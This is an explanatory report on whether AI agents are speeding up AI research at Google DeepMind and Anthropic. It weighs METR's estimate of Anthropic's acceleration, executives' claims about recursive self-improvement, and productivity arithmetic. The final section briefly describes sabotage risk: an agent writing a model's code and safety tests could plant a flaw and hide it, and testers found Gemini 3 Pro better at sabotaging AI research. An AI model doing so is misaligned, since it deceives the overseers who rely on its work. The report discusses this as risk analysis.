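At σ = 0.5, researchers would move most of their saved time to other work, so coding must have become 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. Their total output would be 2.75 times as high. At σ = 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding, so coding need only have become 4.8 times as fast, and their total output would be 2.91 times as high. At σ = 0, they would not produce eight times as much code, because they would write only as much as their other work could use, and that other work could at most double.

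Kwa gives several reasons the figure could be too high. AI may use more lines for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for tasks they did with AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4 times. Assuming AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that researchers' output rose by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write it because working with agents is fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the argument.

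A lower share of coding time would have just as large an effect. If coding took 30% of the time, the simple calculation would give 8^0.3, or 1.87.

Kwa's argument also conflicts with the GitHub evidence. If coding takes half of the time and σ is 0.25, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times as fast to explain an eightfold increase in code. Kwa would conclude that σ must be higher for research. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that much of the extra code is of little value, since the formula assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. Redwood Research argued similarly in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. One objection is that developers at a well-run company are still responsible for the quality of the code they submit.

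To do the same calculation for Google, we would need to know the total amount of code per person, which we can't work out from the share written by AI. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as before AI, a share of 75% would mean four times as much code. With coding at 30% of their time and σ at 1, their output would be about 1.5 times as high. If the total amount of code per person had not grown, the formula would give no gain.

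When computing power also limits progress, even a large gain in researchers' output speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output to the power of 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. Multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 would then make progress 1.77 times as fast. Multiplying it by 1.25, as in the Amdahl example, would make progress only 1.13 times as fast, and a change of that size could easily have failed to show up in Google's capability index.

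### The case for a larger effect

When code takes less work to write, researchers may run valuable experiments that nobody would have run before. Amdahl's law leaves these out, so it gives a minimum speedup for people who use their time well. A researcher who once tried an idea in one form can now have an agent prepare six small versions and run only the best on the large computers. Better code can also save computing power. If bugs ruin a third of a laboratory's training runs and agents halve that number, the same chips produce 25% more usable results. Whitfill and Wu suggest that more careful design and selection could also replace some experiments.

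Agents may also take over the steps that now hold research back. Automated review at He's company is an early case, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That share is a rough measure of quality because it misses faults that take longer to appear, but it gives no sign of a sudden decline. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a tool affects finished software more when it helps at a later stage, because the gain passes through fewer bottlenecks. In their data, autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by 20%.

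Once AI has made coding faster, modest help with the other steps can save more time than eliminating the coding that remains. If coding took no time in the ten-week project, the speed-up would be 1.43. If coding is three times as fast and AI also makes all the other steps 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.7/1.3 + 0.1), or about 1.57. When coding takes only one week of an eight-week project, the other steps take up seven eighths of the time, so speeding them up shortens the project almost in proportion. A laboratory could therefore see little change in its research speed while its agents get better at coding, and a much larger change when they become useful for designing experiments and interpreting the results.

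## Does the report contradict Sergey Brin?

The Argon safety report doesn't contradict Brin's main claim. He said that Gemini models had begun to help build their successors, and Google DeepMind agrees that AI agents already do part of that work. Two stronger claims are harder to reconcile with the report. Brin reportedly also said that AI development inside Google was accelerating. In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement had made the company's recent models better, but the safety report explains Argon's high score differently.

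### What Brin said at the roundtable

According to 凤凰网's summary of the Business Insider article, Brin said Google's researchers and its models now work together on the next version. He cited the series of Flash models Google released before Argon as evidence. He was excited by the rhythm of Google's teams, and said that by the time people saw the video about Argon, the company would already be several models ahead.

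Brin also described Google as starting on the path of RSI. 凤凰网 translates his metaphor as a cycle and IT之家 as a treadmill, but in both versions Google is only at the beginning.

It is less certain that Brin said progress was getting faster. 凤凰网 puts quotation marks around his remarks on the path and on researchers working with models, but it reports the acceleration in its own words, and IT之家's shorter summary leaves it out. Brin may have said it outright, or a journalist may have condensed his praise for the teams' rhythm.

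Vihan Jain, who leads the work on RSI for Gemini, supported Brin's account in a post on X. Jain wrote that the flywheel has moved up a gear when post-training teams stop asking for raw chips and start asking for a quota of Argon. Running Argon also takes chips, so a team that prefers the quota has judged that Argon would make better use of the same computing power, perhaps by writing training examples or grading answers, than the team would by using the chips directly. That is good evidence that Argon is useful for building its successor, but it doesn't show how much sooner the successor will be ready.

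### Brin's part in Gemini

Brin retired in 2019 and later came back to work on Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*). He was unhappy with the company's stumbles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Brin does not run the project. He described his role in June 2026, when he answered questions at AGI House, a meeting place for AI founders in Silicon Valley. *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦"* (Yara, 2026) is a Chinese transcript of the session. Brin called himself something of a disrupter, who asks Kavukcuoglu and his team whether they are really doing what they say and points out neglected ideas. Kavukcuoglu organises the groups and delivers the results. Brin also thought that outsiders exaggerated his personal effect on Gemini's success.

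According to 凤凰网, Brin has pressed Google to put more weight on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and uses his influence as a co-founder to move resources to the projects he considers most effective. By June, he said, the Gemini team was spending most of its time using tools to build tools, such as AI that monitors training runs and AI that generates training data. He tended to think of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can improve itself, though he conceded that the other common definition, AI that can do anything a person can, might be more correct.

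Brin knows this work well, but he was describing a programme he had championed. People close to the work can also misjudge how fast it is going. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down.

### Kavukcuoglu's interview in November

Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from its co-founder Demis Hassabis in August 2026. He remains Google's chief AI architect and helps settle disputes between teams over scarce AI chips, so he probably knows better than almost anyone how much computing power went into Argon and how much AI agents contributed.

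In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu linked self-improvement to two recent changes at Google, better models and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. He also said that Google would never give up human oversight completely, because it feared losing control of a superintelligence.

Accounts of the interview differ on how much Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for the progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) calls it "a major factor", and *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) calls it a significant one. *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Al Bayan, 2026), an Arabic version of the interview in a Dubai newspaper, attributes the progress to self-improvement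 without calling it one factor among several. If self-improvement was only one factor, extra computing power could also have contributed.

Faisal notes that the interview contains no direct quote of Kavukcuoglu saying "recursive self-improvement", and no figure for how much it helped. The phrase is the newspaper's summary. Posts that spread online went much further, and some claimed that Google DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. Someone checked eight such claims against the interview and found that it supported only three.

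Kavukcuoglu also gave a more ordinary account of Google's recovery in the same interview. Al Bayan reports him as saying that nothing had changed overnight. He said Google had identified the investments it needed and made the right bets six or seven months earlier, around late April or May, and that these had gradually produced results. He also said Google drew strength from making its own chips, data centres, models and products.

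Ten days before the interview appeared, Kavukcuoglu had discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) on Google DeepMind's podcast. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Google has not disclosed how much. According to Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026), the agents also decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets, which goes beyond writing code for experiments designed by researchers. Still, Kavukcuoglu said that full RSI was far away.

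### Weak and strong self-improvement

Part of the apparent contradiction comes from the term RSI, which in its weakest meaning requires only that AI take part in research on its successors. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) explains it this way and gives writing code, designing experiments and analysing test results as examples.

Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), based on a May interview with Hassabis, uses a stronger definition of RSI that includes speed: "systems capable of materially accelerating their own development". Hassabis described clear gains in research speed as still to come.

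In the strongest meaning, AI develops one generation after another without people. This is the full loop that Kavukcuoglu called far away.

| Meaning of RSI | Have Google's leaders claimed it? | Does it fit the safety report? |
|---|---|---|
| AI does useful work on its successors | Yes | Yes |
| AI makes the development of its successors materially faster | Apparently, in the November interview | Not if the gain was large and came before mid-October |
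| AI develops successive generations without people | No | No, because people remain involved |

Brin's remark that researchers and models work together belongs in the first row. So does the view of Mostafa Dehghani, a Google DeepMind researcher. According to a summary of the video *AI is Already Building AI*, he said that new models build heavily on earlier ones and that full automation is still a goal.

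People at the leading companies evidently do not all mean the same thing by RSI. In the week of Brin's remarks, Gladstone AI published a report based on interviews with researchers, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and similar companies. Most expected RSI to begin within three to twelve months, according to 凤凰网, whereas Brin thought Google was already starting it. If those researchers had meant only that AI helps with research, they would have had no reason to expect RSI to begin later.

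Some people use the term for a different technique. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies it to models that keep learning after their developers have finished training them. A model could do that without writing any of its successor's code, so Google's finding about the pace of research has little bearing on that technique.

### Taking part without speeding up

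AI can help build a new model without making it ready much sooner. Google's AlphaEvolve agent, for example, cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, which is too little to count as an acceleration of AI research. According to Faisal, the agent had made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, so by Amdahl's law that part must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

Faisal, citing the Argon safety report, writes that the share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Anyone at Google would have noticed such a change, and Brin could reasonably feel that the company had entered a new phase. But these figures describe how people write code, so they support only the weak meaning of RSI.

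The models Brin cited as evidence do not show a speed-up on Google DeepMind's own index. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the last Flash models before Argon, scored almost exactly on the straight-line trend of the previous two years. In Brin's favour, Flash models may well have improved faster than the overall trend, since the trend line began near a larger model. He may also have meant only that AI had helped to build the models, in which case their scores are irrelevant.

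Kavukcuoglu's claim about causes can also be true without any acceleration, if AI has only prevented a slowdown. If the index would have risen by 0.07 points a month without AI, instead of 0.1, then AI would be responsible for 30% of the improvement, which an executive could fairly call a major factor. Kavukcuoglu would be comparing Google's current progress with what it would be without AI, while the safety report compares it with Google's past progress.

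Faster releases are even easier to reconcile with a steady pace of improvement. A company whose models improve by 0.1 points a month could release one model every six months, each 0.6 points better than the last, or one a month, each 0.1 points better. Both schedules add 1.2 points a year. Self-improvement could have helped Google prepare and test the four variants of Gemini 4 more quickly without much affecting how fast its best model improves.

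### Unreleased models and later work

Brin sees models that the public does not. If his impression of acceleration came from those, the acceleration could be absent from the safety report's trend line, which may include only released models.

Brin's remark about being several models further on is weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds. Google released Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon within five weeks of the roundtable, so its staff must already have been working on them at the time of the roundtable, and those three variants alone would make the remark true. AI companies also always have their next models in development when they present the current one. Google's internal models show acceleration only if the newest ones are better than the earlier pace would predict, and Brin did not say whether they are.

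Kavukcuoglu spoke more than six weeks after Google published the safety report. The gains he had in mind may have come mainly from the three newer models, and Google's agents may also have taken on more research in the meantime. His account of agents that control computing power goes further than the October report, which describes agents mainly as assistants that write code and fix bugs. If agents now choose useful experiments at a large scale, the October finding could soon be out of date.

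But the later date can explain only part of the difference. Kavukcuoglu's four releases include Argon, the model that the safety report assesses. Models are released some time after the research behind them, so if self-improvement made these four much better, it must already have been happening in the spring and summer. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration covers that period. Kavukcuoglu's own remark about bets made in late April or May also refers to those months.

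### Executives and safety staff

Google's executives and its safety staff were also addressing different audiences. A safety report needs narrow wording because it has to state whether a model has reached a defined level of risk. A founder discussing the work at a roundtable can speak more broadly.

By November, Google's executives also had to persuade investors. Alphabet plans to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, and in October it lost roughly half a trillion dollars in market value in one day because investors doubted that plan. Self-improvement is part of the company's case for the spending. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called it a "key part of the investment thesis".

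Google DeepMind also had its reputation to repair. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that it was no longer a leading laboratory, and some Gemini researchers hung SemiAnalysis's report at their desks as motivation. Several veteran researchers, including Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, had left after the summer's reorganisation. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times, "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier."

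Google has given two different causes for the same improvement. Different audiences can explain why one speaker stresses AI's contribution and another stresses its limits, but not this discrepancy. Kavukcuoglu also leads the laboratory that published the safety report, so the disagreement is not just between a distant executive and a specialist team.

### Two explanations of Argon's score

The remaining conflict is over why Argon scored above the trend on Google DeepMind's index. In October the laboratory reportedly attributed the score to extra computing power and organisational investment, but in November its head said self-improvement was a major reason for the recent jump in ability.

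Both explanations could be partly right. If self-improvement accounted for half of the 0.4-point gap, or two months of progress at the usual pace, Kavukcuoglu could call that major. The safety report's explanation would then be incomplete, but its finding of no *significant* acceleration could still be correct.

The two explanations might describe the same events. Suppose one of the bets Google made in the spring was to assign more staff and chips to self-improvement, as Brin wanted. That would count as organisational investment, and any resulting gain in Argon would also count as self-improvement. But the safety report would then be misleading on an important point, because Google DeepMind was trying to find out whether AI had sped up its research and would have discounted a possible sign that it had by attributing it to investment.

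The safety report is stronger evidence about the pace of research than either executive's remarks, because it is based on two years of model scores and neither man offered a measurement. It is not stronger evidence about the cause of Argon's score. Google has not published how much of the gap came from computing power, investment or work done by AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether Kavukcuoglu overstated the role of self-improvement in November or his laboratory understated it in October.

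## Why did an outside evaluator find a speed-up at Anthropic?

METR found a speed-up at Anthropic because the company's models have gained points on a capability index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Google DeepMind applied a similar index to its own models and found that they had improved at a steady rate. Epoch AI's public index also suggests that Anthropic's pace changed and Google's did not, so the two laboratories probably differ. The size of Anthropic's speed-up is much less certain, and so is METR's view that AI now causes most of it.

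### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment that METR published on 5 November. METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

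Brinsa reports that Anthropic shared more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw measurements from several stages of training, the company's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test scores for them.

METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could lose it access to companies later. That gives METR a reason to be gentle with Anthropic, but it doesn't clearly bias the estimate upward or downward. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial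 acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw one in the data because they wanted to.

### Twice the earlier pace

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

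METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa attributes this judgement to "most" of the staff who worked on the assessment.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty within one analysis of the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, and at 2.9 Anthropic would have made nearly three years of progress in one.

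Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. An index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models that have taken it, so adding other companies' models can change the scores of Anthropic's. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.4 the better estimate. Alternatively, it says, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores distort the scale and 1.9 may be closer to the truth.

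METR also notes that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic improved unusually slowly between March 2024 and October 2025, because a return to normal would then look like an acceleration. News reports left out most of these caveats. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) says the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, but doesn't mention the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

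That restriction matters because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes its newest models hard to tell apart, and those models determine the recent pace.

### What METR ruled out

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute that grows at a constant rate raises scores steadily, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for each stage of training, so it could compare growth before and after October 2025.

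Growth could have been steady over the whole period apart from one unusually large model. To test this, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Claude Mythos Preview, the large model that Anthropic finished in the spring, is so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, that dprkay found it hard not to see a one-time jump. A line with a jump at Mythos also fits well, but its slope after the jump is still 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the change in slope starts ten weeks after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos, the factor is 1.69.

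The jump therefore accounts for only part of METR's 1.9. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. The error bars on the graph are wide, and dprkay accepts that the whole pattern could be noise.

METR's conclusion about training compute leaves out the chips a laboratory needs for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to get more of them. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company needs more chips to test those ideas.

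Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI doubles what the researchers can do and Anthropic doubles their experimental compute to match. Progress then also doubles:

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this increase and chips for 45%. If the 80% that METR attributes to AI actually covers both, AI's own share would be 0.8 × 55%, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half.

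How much this matters depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the whole increase indirectly. But if Anthropic would have bought them anyway, METR has credited AI with the part of the increase that came from the extra chips.

### Why METR credits AI with about 80%

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8.

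The estimate applies only to the pace in autumn 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. Both could be true if, for instance, a new training method produced quick gains at first and AI agents became useful as those gains ran out.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, according to Cotra. The public report includes quotations from eleven of the company's researchers, who did not all agree. Two mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

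METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. The speed-up therefore came from people working with AI, so Google's finding that people remain involved at Google DeepMind does not by itself rule out a similar speed-up there.

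Cotra checks whether AI could plausibly have had such a large effect. AI can speed up the search for better training methods, but progress also comes from larger training runs. If larger runs contribute no more than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

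Better methods in turn need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of new methods rises only with the square root of researchers' output, so their output would have to be 4 to 9 times as high. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic's researchers may need to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI. The company's staff have informally reported a gain of around 12 times from internal models.

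That is far more than Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, which is that AI multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026. Under Cotra's assumptions, a gain of 2.5 would make methods improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That would put Anthropic at the bottom of METR's range. Newer models may have raised the gain since the spring, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 in a few months would be extraordinary. Staff reports are weak evidence for the higher figure, because people in METR's earlier trials badly misjudged how much time AI saved them.

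### The missing evidence

Anthropic's redactions mainly covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would probably have been the most useful. They measure how quickly better methods reduce the computation a company needs to reach a given level of ability. If that rate had doubled while training compute grew steadily, readers could confirm that better methods caused the acceleration and would only need to explain why the methods had improved.

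Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it can publish. That may be right, but seeing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine them.

METR also could not determine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, because Anthropic dropped the check midway.

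### How Anthropic's own estimate moved

Nine months before METR's assessment, Anthropic argued that its models were not close to automating AI research. Its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most of its tests for autonomous work. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

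METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several flaws in this survey. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%. The form also stated that the company would use the answers to decide whether its model had reached a higher level of risk, and METR thought this wording could lead employees to understate what the model could do.

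Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. These included its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that it had automated a field of research.

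The review also recommended that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and research spending. By the autumn, METR was looking at this kind of data. Anthropic also had less control by then. In the spring it could have vetoed the whole review, though it neither did so nor removed anything. In the autumn it could only redact non-public information.

Anthropic's employees had become more optimistic by the time of Mythos Preview, reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers this very unlikely if it means that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* describes the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

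In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at just below twofold. The public version gave it only as less than twofold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

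Other figures from Anthropic were similar or somewhat lower. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, and a similar document for a model in its smaller Haiku line put it at about 1.7. In early November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's 1.9 lies within the range of Anthropic's own estimates, so METR is less likely to have made a large error of its own. But the two sets of estimates share much of their data, so a flaw in AECI would affect both.

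### A later start on reasoning models

A sceptical explanation attributes the acceleration to reasoning models rather than AI agents. The best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that it was mainly OpenAI's models that began to improve faster then. Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025.

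Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. nostalgebraist sees no reason to explain Anthropic's differently and suggests that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration. It also weakens one argument for AI's role, which is that the faster pace has lasted a year. OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, without much help from agents.

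The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change in its trend. Anthropic may have needed that long to expand the new kind of training, but METR saw data on reinforcement learning and training compute and still credited AI with most of the current acceleration. Readers can't check that judgement because they can't see the grounds for it.

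If reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's pace should settle at about twice the old rate, as OpenAI's did, whereas if AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep increasing. dprkay's guess that the pace was 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and twice the old rate more recently would favour AI as the cause, but the data are too noisy to tell.

### METR's method and Google DeepMind's

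| | METR at Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Index | AECI, based on Epoch's index | GCI, with 123 models and 92 benchmarks |
| Period | March 2024 to October 2025, compared with the following year | Late 2024 to late 2026 |
| Test for a change | Compares the pace before and after October 2025 | Reports one straight line |
| Models | Released and unreleased | Those publicly identified are all released |
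| Compute | Examined internal figures and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause | Cited extra compute as a reason for Argon's high score |
| Other evidence | About fifteen interviews, staff numbers, AI use | Twelve senior staff, engineering tests, records of AI use |
| Who judged | An outside evaluator, subject to redactions | The company itself |
| Result | About 2 times the earlier pace | No significant acceleration |

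METR included unreleased models in its timeline by recording when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This avoids the delays that can distort a timeline of public releases. Mowshowitz argues that with public models alone, one could still claim that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

But unreleased models explain little of the gap between METR's result and Google's. When METR added Anthropic's most recent internal models, its estimate rose only from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If Google's internal models changed its result by a similar amount, its line would bend only slightly.

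Even a doubling of the pace could go unnoticed with the single straight line Google fitted. Suppose the GCI had risen by 0.8 points in the first year and 1.6 in the second. The best straight line through those scores would still rise by 0.1 points a month, the rate Google reports, and no model would be more than 0.2 points from it, which is about the size of the error in one model's score. The change would show up as a run of models below the line in the middle of the two years and above it at both ends. Google could easily check for this by fitting two slopes, as METR did.

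METR and Google DeepMind also treated compute differently. METR asked whether it could explain an acceleration across a year of models, while Google DeepMind used it to explain why one model was above the trend. Outsiders have no figures to check whether the extra compute was enough to explain that result.

### OpenAI's account of its own pace

OpenAI has published a lot about how much its researchers use AI, but it has been more cautious about how much faster AI makes them. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's graph, AI spending by the tenth of researchers who use it most roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day at public prices. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but compute increased greatly at the same time, so the record doesn't establish how much faster AI has made the research.

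Mowshowitz considers METR's result consistent with what OpenAI has been saying. The index offers less support. In nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and then kept a steady pace, even as coding agents improved. So at OpenAI, as at Google, AI use has risen sharply without a visible change in the trend. But much of OpenAI's increase came in the summer of 2026, too late to have much effect on the models it had released by the autumn.

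### Why the two answers differ

**The two laboratories may really differ.** Epoch's public index is the best evidence for this because it measures both companies' models on the same scale. The scores of Google's larger models rose by about 1.5 points a month between June and November 2025 and by about 1.2 points a month after that. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's public models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, although the data are sparse.

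Anthropic's own index, AECI, suggests a gap of similar size. According to dprkay, it has recently risen by about 29 points a year, or 2.4 a month. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 1.3 points a month. If a point on AECI is worth roughly the same as a point on Epoch's index, which is plausible but unconfirmed, Google is now improving its models about as fast as Anthropic did before October 2025.

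The two companies' shares of AI-written code are too similar to explain the gap. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Tom's Hardware, and AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The agents' ability to work without close direction may explain more of it. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

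*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the leading companies, predicts this order, with AI speeding up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI and substantially less at Google DeepMind. The essay's reasons are that Anthropic has better models for the work and has adapted better to using them, while Google's models are substantially worse at coding and machine-learning research. That last judgement is probably too harsh now that Google has Argon. But Google's staff had Argon only from the autumn, whereas Anthropic's had Mythos in the spring, so Google could simply be some months behind.

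**Different data and methods.** Google's index covers 123 models, surely including many from other companies, so it may be fairer to compare its result with METR's estimate of 1.4, which also used other companies' models, than with 1.9. The choice of dates could matter even more. Google's series starts in late 2024, when reasoning models were already spreading. If reasoning training sped up Google's progress at about that time, its line would be steep from the start and would not bend. METR's baseline for Anthropic begins in March 2024, and if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's boost came after that baseline ended. Both companies could then have had the same speed-up from the same cause, but it would appear only in Anthropic's results.

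Google and Anthropic may have had the same modest speed-up, which Google and METR interpreted differently. If Google's pace had been 1.3 times the old rate for a year, its newest model would be 0.36 points above the earlier trend. Argon was about 0.4 points above it. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true figure were also near 1.3. On this reading, Google attributed its extra points to compute and investment and called the acceleration insignificant, while METR attributed Anthropic's mostly to AI and settled on a higher central estimate.

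This would require METR's estimate to be wrong by about as much as METR thinks possible. It would also require Argon's score to reflect faster research, although Gemini 3.8 Flash, released shortly before, was on the trend line. A real difference more likely explains most of the gap, and the choice of models and dates probably exaggerates it. METR could test this by running its AECI analysis on Google's internal models, using the same starting date and the same rule for dating unreleased models.

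## What would a finding of acceleration require Google to do?

If Google found that one of its models had substantially sped up AI progress, its own rules would require it to show that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model or using it in risky ways inside the company. The rules also recommend stronger protection against theft for such a model. They would not require Google to pause or slow development of the next model.

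These rules are in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google published on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that this was still the newest version on 23 September, three weeks before Argon's general release.

### Why a safety report covers the pace of research

Faster AI research would bring useful models sooner and is not harmful in itself, but Google is concerned that it could make every other danger from AI harder to manage. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes several ways this could happen.

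One risk is that progress could outrun oversight. Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation of models every twelve months, and testers and regulators need nine months to understand its dangers and agree on safeguards. If research becomes twice as fast, the next generation arrives after six months, three months before testers and regulators have finished their work on the last one.

Someone could also steal a model that can speed up research. A thief who copied its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could remove its safeguards and use it to develop more powerful models that have none. This would take a lot of computing power, which is consistent with Google's remark that most of its scenarios involve well-resourced attackers.

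A laboratory may also be unable to trust the AI it relies on for research. An agent that writes both the code for a new model and its safety tests could leave a flaw in the model and write tests that hide it. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage. Google's last concern, a political and economic one, is that a few companies or countries could gain a destabilising amount of power if they automate AI research far ahead of the rest.

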